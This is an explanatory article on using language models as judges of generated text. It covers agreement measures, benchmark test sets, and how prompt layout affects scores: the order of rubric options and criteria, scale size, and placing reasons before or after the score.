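# Language models as judges of generated text: output order, candidate order and prompt tuning

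## What a language-model judge does and how it is checked

A language-model judge is a large language model instructed to assess text by scoring it, picking the better of two texts, or ranking several. The text being assessed is the candidate, and the judge's final answer, whether a score, a choice or a tie, is the verdict. Researchers use judges to rank chatbots, to supply the reward signal when they train new models, and to select the best of several answers before a user sees any of them. Companies use them too. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point to hundreds of documented production systems that include a judge.

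### Why counting shared words falls short

The older automatic method scores a summary or translation by comparing it with a reference, usually a version that a person wrote. ROUGE, the usual measure for summaries, counts the word sequences that the two texts share, and BLEU does much the same for translations. This works tolerably well when there are only a few correct ways to word the text. But "the guard lost his footing" and "the soldier slipped" mean nearly the same thing and share only the word "the". Adding "not" to a sentence can also reverse its meaning while leaving the overlap almost perfect.

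*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) tested how well overlap scores match human judgments. It compared how ROUGE and human experts ranked 16 summarisation models, based on the models' summaries of 100 news articles. For coherence, ROUGE-L, a common variant, had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with the experts, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was higher for factual consistency (0.71 when measuring overlap in three-word sequences), perhaps because most of the models copied heavily from the article.

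Part of the problem was that overlap scores measured similarity to references that were themselves mediocre. Experts gave the references an average of 3.26 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 4.16 for summaries made by simply copying the article's first three sentences. Many references were bullet points strung together, and some contained click-bait for other stories.

A language-model judge doesn't need a reference text, but it can use one where a correct answer exists. The user writes the criteria in ordinary language and adds the candidate text and the article or question it responds to. In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write the process as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where the model P takes the material x joined to a prompt C and produces an evaluation E. The model receives the instructions and the candidate as a single text, so changing either can change the evaluation.

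The practice became common in 2023. Cheng-Han Chiang and Hung-yi Lee proposed giving a model the same rating instructions as human raters, and Liu and colleagues proposed G-Eval, a related scoring method. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the approach its usual name and reported that GPT-4, then the strongest model available, agreed with people more than 80% of the time. That figure is dated but still cited to justify using judges, and it needs some explanation.

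### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging

One of the SummEval articles concerns a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover. Three of the machine-written summaries went roughly like this:

- Summary A tells of the fall, the guard's scramble to his feet and the tourist who filmed it, in that order.
- Summary B opens with the tourist and continues "he lost his footing", so that the tourist seems to have fallen.
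- Summary C stutters: the incident was "caught on camera camera camera".

In pointwise judging, the judge receives the article and one summary, returns a score, and then does the same for each of the other two summaries. It might give A a 4 for coherence, B a 3 and C a 2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt for a whole-number score from 1 to 10 covering helpfulness, accuracy and clarity.

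In pairwise judging, the judge receives two summaries together and names the better one. Some prompts require a choice, while others allow a tie. A few of those that allow ties distinguish a tie between two good summaries from a tie between two bad ones.

In listwise judging, all three summaries go into one prompt, and the judge returns either a ranking (such as A, B, C) or just the winner. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the judges receive four answers in shuffled order and pick the best.

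One reason to prefer pointwise scoring is that it takes fewer calls to the model. Scoring 16 summaries of an article takes 16 calls, while comparing every pair takes 120. However, Zheng and colleagues note that separate scores can miss a subtle difference between two candidates, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than preferences do when the judge model changes. Gu and colleagues cite research in which judges matched people better on pairwise comparisons than on scores. Scores can be converted to preferences but not the reverse, since two pointwise scores imply a preference, or a tie if they are equal.

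### How the verdict comes out of the model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, meaning the prompt plus whatever the model has already written. The software picks one token, appends it, and the computation runs again. For a prompt x, the probability of a whole answer y₁ … yₙ is therefore a product:

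P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Each token a language model generates depends only on the text before it. Chiang and Lee (2023) point out in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* that if the prompt asks a judge for a score and then an explanation, the score therefore cannot depend on the explanation.

A score is therefore one pick from several possible scores. Suppose that when the model is about to score summary A, it assigns probability 0.6 to "4", 0.3 to "5" and 0.1 to "3". Before picking, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, so repeated runs would give a 4 about six times in ten. At T = 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At T = 0, by convention, the software takes the most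 probable token.

Norman and colleagues ran all their judges at temperature 0, while Chiang and Lee, in their main experiments, drew 20 outputs per candidate at temperature 1 and averaged the scores. Averaging gives a finer scale than whole numbers do.

### Measuring agreement with people

Researchers check the judge by running it on candidates that people have already assessed and computing how closely its verdicts match the human assessments.

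For scores, the usual measures are two correlation coefficients. Pearson's r asks how nearly the judge's scores x and the human scores y fall on a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The result is 1 for a perfect rising line, 0 for no linear relation and −1 for a perfect falling line. Kendall's τ (tau) looks only at order. It takes every pair of candidates, counts the pairs that judge and people put in the same order, subtracts the pairs that they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs. (Whole-number scores produce many ties, and a common variant adjusts the divisor for them.)

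The experts' average coherence scores for the three palace summaries were 5.0, 2.7 and 3.3. A judge that answered 4, 3 and 2 would have two pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order, so τ = (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33, and r is 0.71. The crowd workers' averages of 3.4, 3.2 and 3.0 give the same r and τ, although the crowd workers hardly distinguished the summaries. Neither coefficient depends on the level or the spread of the scores, so a judge that gave every candidate one point too many could still correlate perfectly. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) adds a second check for this reason. Of its 54 judges, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with people, but only 27 also passed a test of outright agreement.

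Three summaries are too few to draw conclusions from. Across all of SummEval, Fabbri and colleagues found a correlation close to zero between crowd workers' ratings and experts' ratings, so it matters a lot whose ratings a judge is supposed to match.

The correlation also depends on how the scores are grouped. Chiang and Lee describe two methods. One computes a single coefficient over all 1,600 SummEval summaries. The other computes a coefficient over the 16 summaries of each article and averages the 100 results, which tests whether the judge can tell apart different summaries of the same text. They use the first method for Pearson and the second for Kendall. The ROUGE figures above use a third method, which correlates the average scores of whole summarisation models. Values of τ from different methods are not comparable.

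For preferences, the simplest measure is accuracy, which is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the candidate that people picked, or the one known to be correct. Guessing gets 50% if there are two possible verdicts and about 33% if a tie is also allowed. In the 2023 result, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes when ties were left out, and the experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The 85% is based on 859 votes and the 66% on 1,343, so the better-known figure leaves out over a third of the votes, including those for every pair on which GPT-4's verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. Agreement also depends on which pairs are judged. Zheng and colleagues found agreement of about 70% when the two chatbots being compared were close in quality, and nearly 100% when they were far apart.

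Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for guessing. If pₒ is the observed agreement between two raters and pₑ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater uses each label, then:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below it. If a judge and a person agree on 85% of items and both use two labels equally often, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70. If both instead call 90% of the items "acceptable", chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the same 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17. A judge that always answered "acceptable" would agree with this person on 90% of the items and have a kappa of 0.

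Norman and colleagues report that a judge with 85% agreement on the MT-Bench data has a kappa of about 0.48. Much of this gap probably comes from ties, although they attribute it to chance agreement. If three labels are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. Their percentage excludes the pairs that people called a tie, but their kappa appears to include them. Zheng and colleagues found 66% agreement with ties included, which gives a kappa of 0.49 under the same assumption. A percentage and a kappa reported together may therefore describe different items.

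What counts as a high kappa is partly a matter of convention. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) counts values above 0.8 as strong and above 0.6 as moderate, but notes that opinions vary. It is more useful to compare a judge's kappa with the kappa between people on the same task. In *Judge's Verdict* the average kappa between two people was 0.80. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, two experts reached only 0.43, so a judge's 0.54 looks respectable, although it measures agreement with the experts' majority, which is steadier than any single expert. Plain kappa also treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5, so some researchers use a weighted version for scores.

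### The test sets

Six collections of labelled texts come up again and again in research on judges. They differ mainly in where the "right" answer comes from.

SummEval and Topical-Chat provide human scores. In SummEval, five crowd workers and three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The experts' agreement, measured on a chance-corrected scale like kappa's, rose from 0.41 to 0.71 after a second round in which they could see each other's scores and revisited their larger disagreements. The version of Topical-Chat used in research on judges has 360 replies to 60 conversations, rated for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness (whether the reply uses a fact supplied with the conversation).

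MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from roleplay to mathematics. Six chatbots answered them, and 58 raters, most of them graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers they preferred.

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) thought that preference votes reflected too much personal taste, so in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* they introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs with more objective answers. In each pair, one output follows the instruction and the other does not, though the one that doesn't often looks more polished. Experts agree on 94% of the pairs. Zeng and colleagues contrast this with 63% agreement on MT-Bench, where they put the guessing rate at 50%. But the 63% figure includes ties, which lower the guessing rate to 33%, so the 81% agreement without ties is a fairer comparison. Zeng and colleagues also built 319 of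 the pairs to mislead judges, discarding candidates that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right, so low scores on those pairs are partly by design.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that crowd workers tend to favour the longer or more plausible answer to hard questions because they cannot check either one. Their benchmark therefore relies more on verifiable correctness. Each of its 350 pairs contains a correct and an incorrect answer to a question in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding. Both answers come from the same model, so style offers few clues to which is correct. The judge sees each pair twice, with the order swapped, and contradictory verdicts count as errors, so a judge guessing at random would score 25%.

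RewardBench is the largest, with nearly 3,000 prompts covering chat, deliberately tricky chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. It was built to test reward models (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, *RewardBench*, 2024), which score answers for quality and are used to train other models, but researchers now test judges on it as well. It contains all 419 LLMBar pairs and 105 from MT-Bench, so results on RewardBench are not fully independent of results on those two. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), mostly sets one good answer against three bad ones, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%.

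## What the judge's prompt contains and how its parts are ordered

A pointwise judge can work from a very short prompt. Chiang and Lee list four basic parts: a description of the task, a definition of the quality being rated, the candidate, and a closing request for the rating. Many prompts add a description of each score, steps to follow, worked examples, a reference answer and the source text. The prompt below has all of these and is used to get a coherence score for Summary B, the one in which the tourist seems to fall over.

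| Part | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Task description | You will read a news article and a summary of it. Rate the coherence of the summary. |
| Criterion | In a coherent summary the sentences fit together and come in a sensible order, so that the reader can tell what happened and to whom. Do not mark a summary down for leaving facts out. |
| Score scale | 1: the sentences do not connect. 2: the reader can follow only parts of it. 3: the reader can follow it but has to guess at some links. 4: it reads well apart from one small lapse. 5: every sentence leads clearly to the next. |
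| Evaluation steps | First work out who did what in the article. Then go through the summary sentence by sentence, checking the order of events and whom each pronoun refers to. Then choose the score whose description fits best. |
| Worked example | "The ferry ran aground at dawn. She had called the coastguard. Tugs freed it by noon." Score: 3, because the reader cannot tell who "she" is. |
| Reference answer | This summary deserves a 5: "A guard at Buckingham Palace slipped on a manhole cover and fell. He scrambled to his feet while a tourist filmed him." |
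| Source text | (the full article) |
| Candidate | (Summary B) |
| Output instruction | Give your reasons in two or three sentences. Then write "Score:" and a whole number from 1 to 5. |

The article matters even though the judge rates only coherence. On its own, Summary B might read as a coherent story about a tourist who fell, and only the article shows that it was the guard who fell. The last sentence of the criterion distinguishes coherence from relevance, which SummEval rates separately.

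The parts of the judge's prompt have no standard order. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) puts the rubric before the candidate, while *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) puts it after the candidate in an otherwise nearly identical template. Neither group tested which order works better. Putting the rubric first gives the model the criteria before it reaches the candidate, whereas putting it last places the criteria closer to the verdict.

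### Evaluation steps that the model writes

Writing evaluation steps by hand for every criterion takes time, so *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) had the judge model write them. A person writes the task description and the criterion and ends the prompt with "Evaluation Steps:", and the model continues with a numbered list. For coherence, the model's three steps were to identify the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score from 1 to 5.

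The steps don't depend on any particular article, so the same list works for every summary. The software appends the article, the summary and a form with a single blank, where the model fills in the coherence score. G-Eval then averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities.

The generated steps can change the task, so they are worth reading before use. The second coherence step is to check whether the summary covers the article's key points, which is closer to relevance than to coherence. In the prompt for rating how engaging a chatbot's reply is, the last step is to explain the rating briefly, but the form below it is for scores only.

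With GPT-4 as the judge, G-Eval reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with the experts across SummEval's four criteria. (Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of scores.) ROUGE-L reached 0.165, and UniEval, an evaluator trained for the purpose, reached 0.474. The generated steps may contribute little to G-Eval's result, since Chiang and Lee found that they often just paraphrase the criteria and don't always help. *SEEval* (Wu, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) later matched or beat G-Eval on most comparisons with a prompt built around self-explanation, and it ran 20 times as fast.

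### Checklists

A checklist splits a criterion into questions that the judge can answer with yes or no. For coherence, they might be:

- Does each sentence follow from the one before it?
- Is it clear whom every pronoun refers to?
- Are the events in an order that a reader can follow?
- Is the summary free of stray repetition?

In CheckEval, an early checklist method for summaries, people write the questions and the score is the share of yes answers. Summary A would get 4 out of 4. Summary B would fail on the pronoun and Summary C on "camera camera camera", so both would get 3 out of 4, even though the experts preferred C to B. This scoring counts a repeated word as heavily as a sentence that misleads the reader, so some checklist methods give the questions different weights.

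Checklists are attractive because each yes-or-no answer is easy to check and the answers show why a score is low. *AutoChecklist* (2026), a software library that collects methods for generating checklists, also presents yes-or-no answers as a way to avoid the subjectivity of numerical scores.

In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested whether checklists make judges agree more with people. GPT-4o wrote a checklist for each task in six ways. Some versions were longer or shorter, one had GPT-4o criticise and revise its own draft, and one asked for questions about specific content, such as whether the answer gives Mount Everest's height as 8,849 metres. Eight judges then answered the checklist questions and gave an overall verdict for 885 pairs of answers from an extended version of LLMBar and for 250 answers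 that experts had scored from 1 to 5.

On the pairs, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. Often the best approach was to run the judge ten times without a checklist and add one only if the verdicts disagreed. This selective use made a significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. It made no significant difference on the scored answers, where half of the judges did worst with the basic checklist. Agreement among the experts on those answers was low (correlations of 0.35 on the easier half and 0.52 on the harder half), so there was less of a standard for a checklist to match. No single way of writing the checklist was best across judges and tasks.

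### What criteria and reference answers add

Yamauchi and colleagues tested how much the criteria and the reference answer helped by removing them from the prompt. Two judges scored answers from BiGGen Bench, a test set with a separate handwritten rubric for every question. Each score was the average of five runs, and the table gives the scores' correlation with human scores.

| The prompt includes | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
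|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Removing the reference answer lowers GPT-4o's performance by 0.028 and removing the criteria lowers it by 0.075, but removing both lowers it by 0.179. Each can partly make up for the loss of the other, presumably because a good reference answer illustrates much of what the criteria describe. The descriptions of the middle scores mattered little, since a rubric that described only scores 1 and 5 did about as well as one that described all five.

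Criteria probably matter more when they are written for a single question than when they describe a general quality like coherence, because they can include the facts that a good answer needs. When Liu and colleagues cut their SummEval prompt to a bare request for a score from 1 to 5, GPT-4's correlation fell only from 0.514 to 0.479.

In newer models, extra detail in the prompt seems to affect the kind of error more than the number of errors. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with prompts at three levels of detail. In one task, the models marked 600 answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong, with the correct answer supplied. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and the level of detail typically changed it by less than half a percentage point. But the share of errors that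 were wrongly accepted answers fell from 81% with the shortest prompt to 52% with the longest. A typical judge made only about 21 errors, so it wrongly accepted roughly 17 answers with the shortest prompt and 11 with the longest. The longest prompt added principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples together, so it is unclear which of them made the judges stricter.

A reference answer should deserve full marks. Li, Dou and colleagues tried references labelled with each score from 1 to 5. When the reference had a score of 1 to 4, three of their five judges tended to give the candidate that same score. Full-mark references distorted the scores much less and gave some of the highest correlations with human scores.

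Worked examples may carry a similar risk. The same researchers began their study after they added one example of a 4-point answer to the prompt of a judge of financial advice and saw its scores for unrelated answers shift. The ferry example in the prompt above, which has a score of 3, could have the same effect.

### The order of the score descriptions

A rubric with a description for each score is in effect a multiple-choice question. Li, Dou and colleagues tested whether the order and labels of the options affect the choice. Their judges, all at temperature 0, scored the same answers with the descriptions ordered from 1 to 5, from 5 to 1 and shuffled. They also scored them with letters or Roman numerals in place of Arabic numerals.

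Reversing the list changed between 20% and 24% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the test set, mostly by one point. It changed between 32% and 46% of the scores from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Switching to letters changed between 18% and 20% of GPT-4o's scores.

Agreement with human scores changed far less. On BiGGen Bench, GPT-4o's rank correlation with those scores was 0.567 in the usual layout, 0.584 with the list reversed and 0.563 with letters. It was highest, at 0.595, with the list shuffled, although Li, Dou and colleagues warn against shuffling and recommend reversed lists or letters. The evidence for reversing is a little better, since it raised all five judges' correlations on BiGGen Bench, but the gains were at most 0.03, and reversing lowered several correlations on the other test sets.

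Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, looked for the cause by testing whether judges favour certain places in the list of scores. If the list always ran from 1 to 5 and most summaries deserved a 4, even an unbiased judge would mostly choose the fourth place. They therefore used ten orderings for each candidate, five rotations of the ascending list (1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and so on) and five of the descending list, so that every score appears twice in every place. A judge that always gives a summary a 4 will then choose each place in two of the ten runs, or 20% of the time.

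The researchers ran six open-weight judges on MT-Bench, SummEval, Vicuna-Bench (a second set of chatbot answers) and HANNA (short stories rated on six criteria). The table shows how often each judge chose the first and last places on SummEval. The last column shows how much higher the judge's correlation with the experts (Pearson's r) was when its scores were averaged over the ten orderings than over ten runs in the usual order.

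| Judge | First place | Last place | Gain in r |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 0.083 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 0.018 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 0.050 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 0.011 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 0.035 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 0.027 |

Gemma-3-27B chose the last position almost three times as often as the first, GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first, and GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. A fixed layout that suits one judge may therefore not suit another.

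Rewording the prompt did little to help. Telling the judge to ignore the order left the bias almost unchanged, asking for a step-by-step check reduced it by 8%, and writing the options as running prose made it 21% stronger. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by a third, which is another reason to prefer a pair of examples to a single one from the middle of the scale.

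Averaging the judge's scores over several orderings of the rubric cancels the bias and often improves agreement with people. Agreement improved significantly in 8 of the 12 combinations of judge and human-rated test set, and never became significantly worse. Random orderings worked as well as balanced ones. Three orderings gave about 70% of the gain, and five gave 87%.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reordering improves agreement mainly for strongly biased judges, but more biased judges did not always gain more. On SummEval, Qwen3.5-9B gained more than the far more biased Gemma-3-27B, and on HANNA, Gemma-3-12B was the second most biased judge and gained nothing. Part of the benefit probably comes from the finer scale that averaging gives. At temperature 0, ten runs in the same order almost always give the same whole number, while ten different orders can produce an average like 3.6.

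The ordering matters most when the scores are used to pick a winner. With four candidates per prompt, switching from the usual order to the average over ten orderings changed the top candidate on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, changed its winner on 21% to 38%. Ties probably also explain some of these changes, because a judge that scores in whole numbers will often give two or three of the four candidates the same top score.

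### Several criteria in one prompt

To save calls, a prompt can list several criteria and ask for a score on each. Xu and colleagues found that the order of the criteria also affects the scores. They rotated the four SummEval criteria and the six HANNA criteria in the same balanced way and compared each criterion's average score across positions in the list. Position had a significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion.

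The gap between a criterion's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions averaged 0.2 to 0.5 points on the five-point scale, depending on the judge and the test set. The largest gap was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on SummEval. On HANNA, the same judge scored engagement 0.52 points above its overall average when engagement came first and 0.25 points below when it came fourth.

Averaging over different orders helped here too. It raised correlation significantly in 6 of 12 combinations, and the largest gain was 0.09. Another way to avoid the problem is to ask about one criterion at a time, as G-Eval does, but this requires one call per criterion.

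### The size and range of the scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six judges and twelve graduate students score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. They compared the judges' average with the students' average using the intraclass correlation, which, unlike Pearson's r, drops when one side scores consistently higher than the other. The correlation was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

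On the SummEval items the order was the same, with values of 0.582, 0.567 and 0.463. But on MT-Bench the 0–10 scale did best. Each of these comparisons used only 25 items. The students also agreed least with one another on the 0–10 scale, which may partly explain its poor results.

The range matters more when its midpoint has a meaning of its own. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had their ten models rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity on four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100) and converted all the results to the 1–7 range. Changing only the scale moved a judge's average toxicity score by up to 0.93 points, and most of the effect came from the −3 to 3 scale. Toxicity has no natural negative half, but a judge might still give a harmless sentence a 0 to mean neutral, which converts to 4 out of 7. Without that scale, the average difference in toxicity scores was only 0.07 points. For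 sentiment, which does run from negative to positive, the average difference across all four scales was 0.06 points.

The reported errors are also smaller on the finer scales, at 0.44 points per item on 0–1 and 0–100 compared with 0.55 on the two coarser scales. But one of the coarser scales is the troublesome −3 to 3 scale, which may account for much of the difference.

Scale size also affects how strongly a judge favours certain places in the list of scores. Xu and colleagues repeated their test with rubrics of two, three, five and nine points, and the bias was weakest at three or five points for five of the six judges. They measured it with Cramér's V, which is 0 when a judge chooses all places equally often and 1 when it always chooses the same one. For Gemma-3-27B, V rose from 0.114 with five points to 0.220 with nine. This exaggerates the increase, because the nine-point figure covers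 only HANNA and SummEval, where this judge was already more biased. On those two sets, the five-point figure is about 0.15.

For a quality like coherence, a five-point scale is a reasonable default, although there is little evidence that it works better than a 0–100 scale. Using the same scale throughout a project matters more, because scores converted from one scale to another are not always equivalent. When Li, Zhao and colleagues compared each judge's scores for the same items across their three scales, the intraclass correlation averaged 0.95 for toxicity but only 0.74 for the answers in MT-Bench.

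## Asking for the reasons before or after the score

A prompt can ask the judge to give its reasons before or after the score. The criteria and the candidate stay the same, but when the reasons come first, the model has them in its context as it generates the score.

### The argument for reasons first

Let x be the prompt, r the reasons and s the score. The two kinds of prompt split the probability of the whole answer in different ways:

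Score-first: P(s | x) × P(r | x, s)

Reason-first: P(r | x) × P(s | x, r)

The score depends on the reasons only in the second line. For Summary B, in which the tourist seems to fall, a score-first judge outputs a number before it has written anything about who fell. A reason-first judge may first write that "he" seems to mean the tourist, although it was the guard who slipped in the article. A low score then becomes much more probable.

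If a judge's probabilities were perfectly consistent, the order would not change the probability of each score, because averaging P(s | x, r) over all the reasons r it might write would give P(s | x). Language models are not guaranteed to be consistent in this way. A score-first judge produces its score in a single step, whereas a reason-first judge gets another step of computation, and more text to use, with every word of the reasons it writes.

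If a judge writes its reasons before the score, a mistake in the reasons will probably affect the score. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), language models rated how plausible answers to commonsense questions were, with and without a short argument in the prompt. Their ratings rose after an argument for the answer and fell after an argument against it, much as human ratings did.

Many judges answer in JSON, a text format with named fields that software can read easily. Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, compared two layouts that differ only in the order of the fields:

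```
{"score": 5, "reasons": "..."}
{"reasons": "...", "score": 5}
```

A program that reads the answer looks up each field by name, so it works the same whether the score or the reasons come first. But the model writes from left to right, so it writes the fields in the order the layout lists them. This makes it easy to change the order by accident. Software that sorts fields alphabetically would put "reasons" before "score", but "rating" before "reasons".

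Diffusion language models, a less common type, are an exception because they can fill in a text out of order, so the order on the page need not match the order in which they work out the answer. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) tests these models on mathematics problems with reasoning-first and answer-first layouts.

### How far the order moves the scores

Chen and colleagues collected dialogues that language models had written for characters in a simulated town and sorted them by hand into 25 sets of four to six. Each set had at least one fault, such as repetition or a contradiction between two dialogues. The judge read a whole set and scored it from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems).

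The prompt also contained five special rules, which the researchers had added after earlier trials. One required the judge to consider the number of issues before their impact, and another required it to give more weight to aspects with significant issues instead of averaging across all aspects.

The judges were the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each scored every set ten times under six output instructions. The instructions used two wordings, one showing an example of the JSON output and the other describing its format. Each wording had three versions, which asked for the score only, the score and then the reasons, or the reasons and then the score. The table gives the average scores for five of the eight combinations of model and wording.

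| Judge | Wording | Score only | Score-first | Reason-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June | Description | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-3.5, November | Example | 4.51 | 5.49 | 7.66 |
| GPT-4, June | Description | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4, November | Example | 8.18 | 7.55 | 7.39 |
| GPT-4, November | Description | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

With the June version of GPT-4, putting the reasons first raised the average score from 3.26 to 5.34, even though the model gave similar reasons in both orders. The November version scored almost the same in both orders, and Chen and colleagues report it as the only exception among the four models. Its scores depended more on the wording, averaging 8.18 with the example and 6.74 with the description when it gave only a score.

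The special rules may explain part of the effect. When the researchers removed them, most scores fell and the differences between the output formats shrank. The order may have mattered more with the rules in place because a judge that has already listed the issues can count them when it applies a rule about their number. This test covered only one set of dialogues, with 50 runs for each combination of model and format.

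Chen and colleagues suggest that reason-first prompts may lead to a fuller understanding of the task. Their experiment can't confirm this or show that the scores became more accurate, because they chose not to compare them with human ratings. The reason-first judges may have given higher scores because they found faults better or because they were harsher on everything, and the experiment included no faultless dialogues to distinguish the two. The scores shifted by up to 2.2 points on a ten-point scale, which is enough to make comparisons between scores collected with different prompt layouts unreliable.

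*A Better LLM Evaluator for Text Generation* (Chu, Chen and Nakayama, 2024) presents a second version of the experiment. It repeats much of the first paper's text and mainly adds a step that optimises the prompt, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence about order.

### Which order agrees better with people

Chiang and Lee had already compared the two orders against human ratings in 2023. Their judge was the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They kept the task description and the criteria fixed and changed only the closing request, in four ways:

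- The score-only prompt ended with a form marked "scores ONLY".
- The open question asked, for example, how coherent the summary was on a scale of 1 to 5, and left the form of the answer to the model.
- The score-first prompt asked for a rating and then an explanation of it.
- The reason-first prompt asked for an analysis, as concise as possible, and then a rating.

The table gives the correlation (Pearson's r) with human ratings on SummEval.

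| Prompt | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| Open question | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| Score-first | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| Reason-first | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

Asking for an explanation helped on every criterion, whether it came before or after the score. The reason-first judge beat GPT-4 on coherence, but GPT-4 did better on the other three criteria. Chiang and Lee calculated GPT-4's coherence correlation, 0.581, from score-only answers that Liu and colleagues had released.

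The order itself mattered much less. Reason-first did better on three criteria and score-first did better on relevance. Across all four, score-first averaged an r of 0.50 and a Kendall's τ of 0.358, while reason-first averaged 0.52 and 0.356. Chiang and Lee found neither order significantly better. They suggest collecting some scores with each prompt and averaging them.

The difference between coherence and relevance persisted when the temperature was changed or an instruction was added to the start of the prompt. The instruction in the last row of the table below described the model as a helpful, polite and honest assistant.

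| Setting | Coherence, score-first | Coherence, reason-first | Relevance, score-first | Relevance, reason-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.509 | 0.444 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.526 | 0.605 | 0.485 | 0.392 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 0.548 | 0.589 | 0.487 | 0.319 |
| Assistant instruction | 0.596 | 0.596 | 0.478 | 0.406 |

Asking for the score first did better on relevance every time, and asking for the reasons first did as well or better on coherence. On consistency, the better order changed with the temperature. The best order may therefore depend on the criterion, but Chiang and Lee don't explain why it would, and four criteria from one test set are too few to support a general rule.

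Both prompts that asked for explanations were also more stable than the method they were meant to improve on, a score-only prompt with G-Eval's generated steps. On coherence, that method's correlation fell from 0.450 at temperature 1 to 0.356 at temperature 0.3, and to 0.325 with the assistant instruction.

The results on Topical-Chat also favour asking for an explanation, but they don't clearly show which order is better. Chiang and Lee calculated r both over the whole dataset and within each conversation. The two methods give different results for the other prompts, but the published reason-first figures are identical to three decimal places on all four criteria, so at least one set is probably a copying error. The error matters most for groundedness, where the reason-first correlation is 0.725 in both tables, while the score-first correlation is 0.580 by the first method and 0.771 by the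 second. Either order could be better, depending on which reason-first figure is right.

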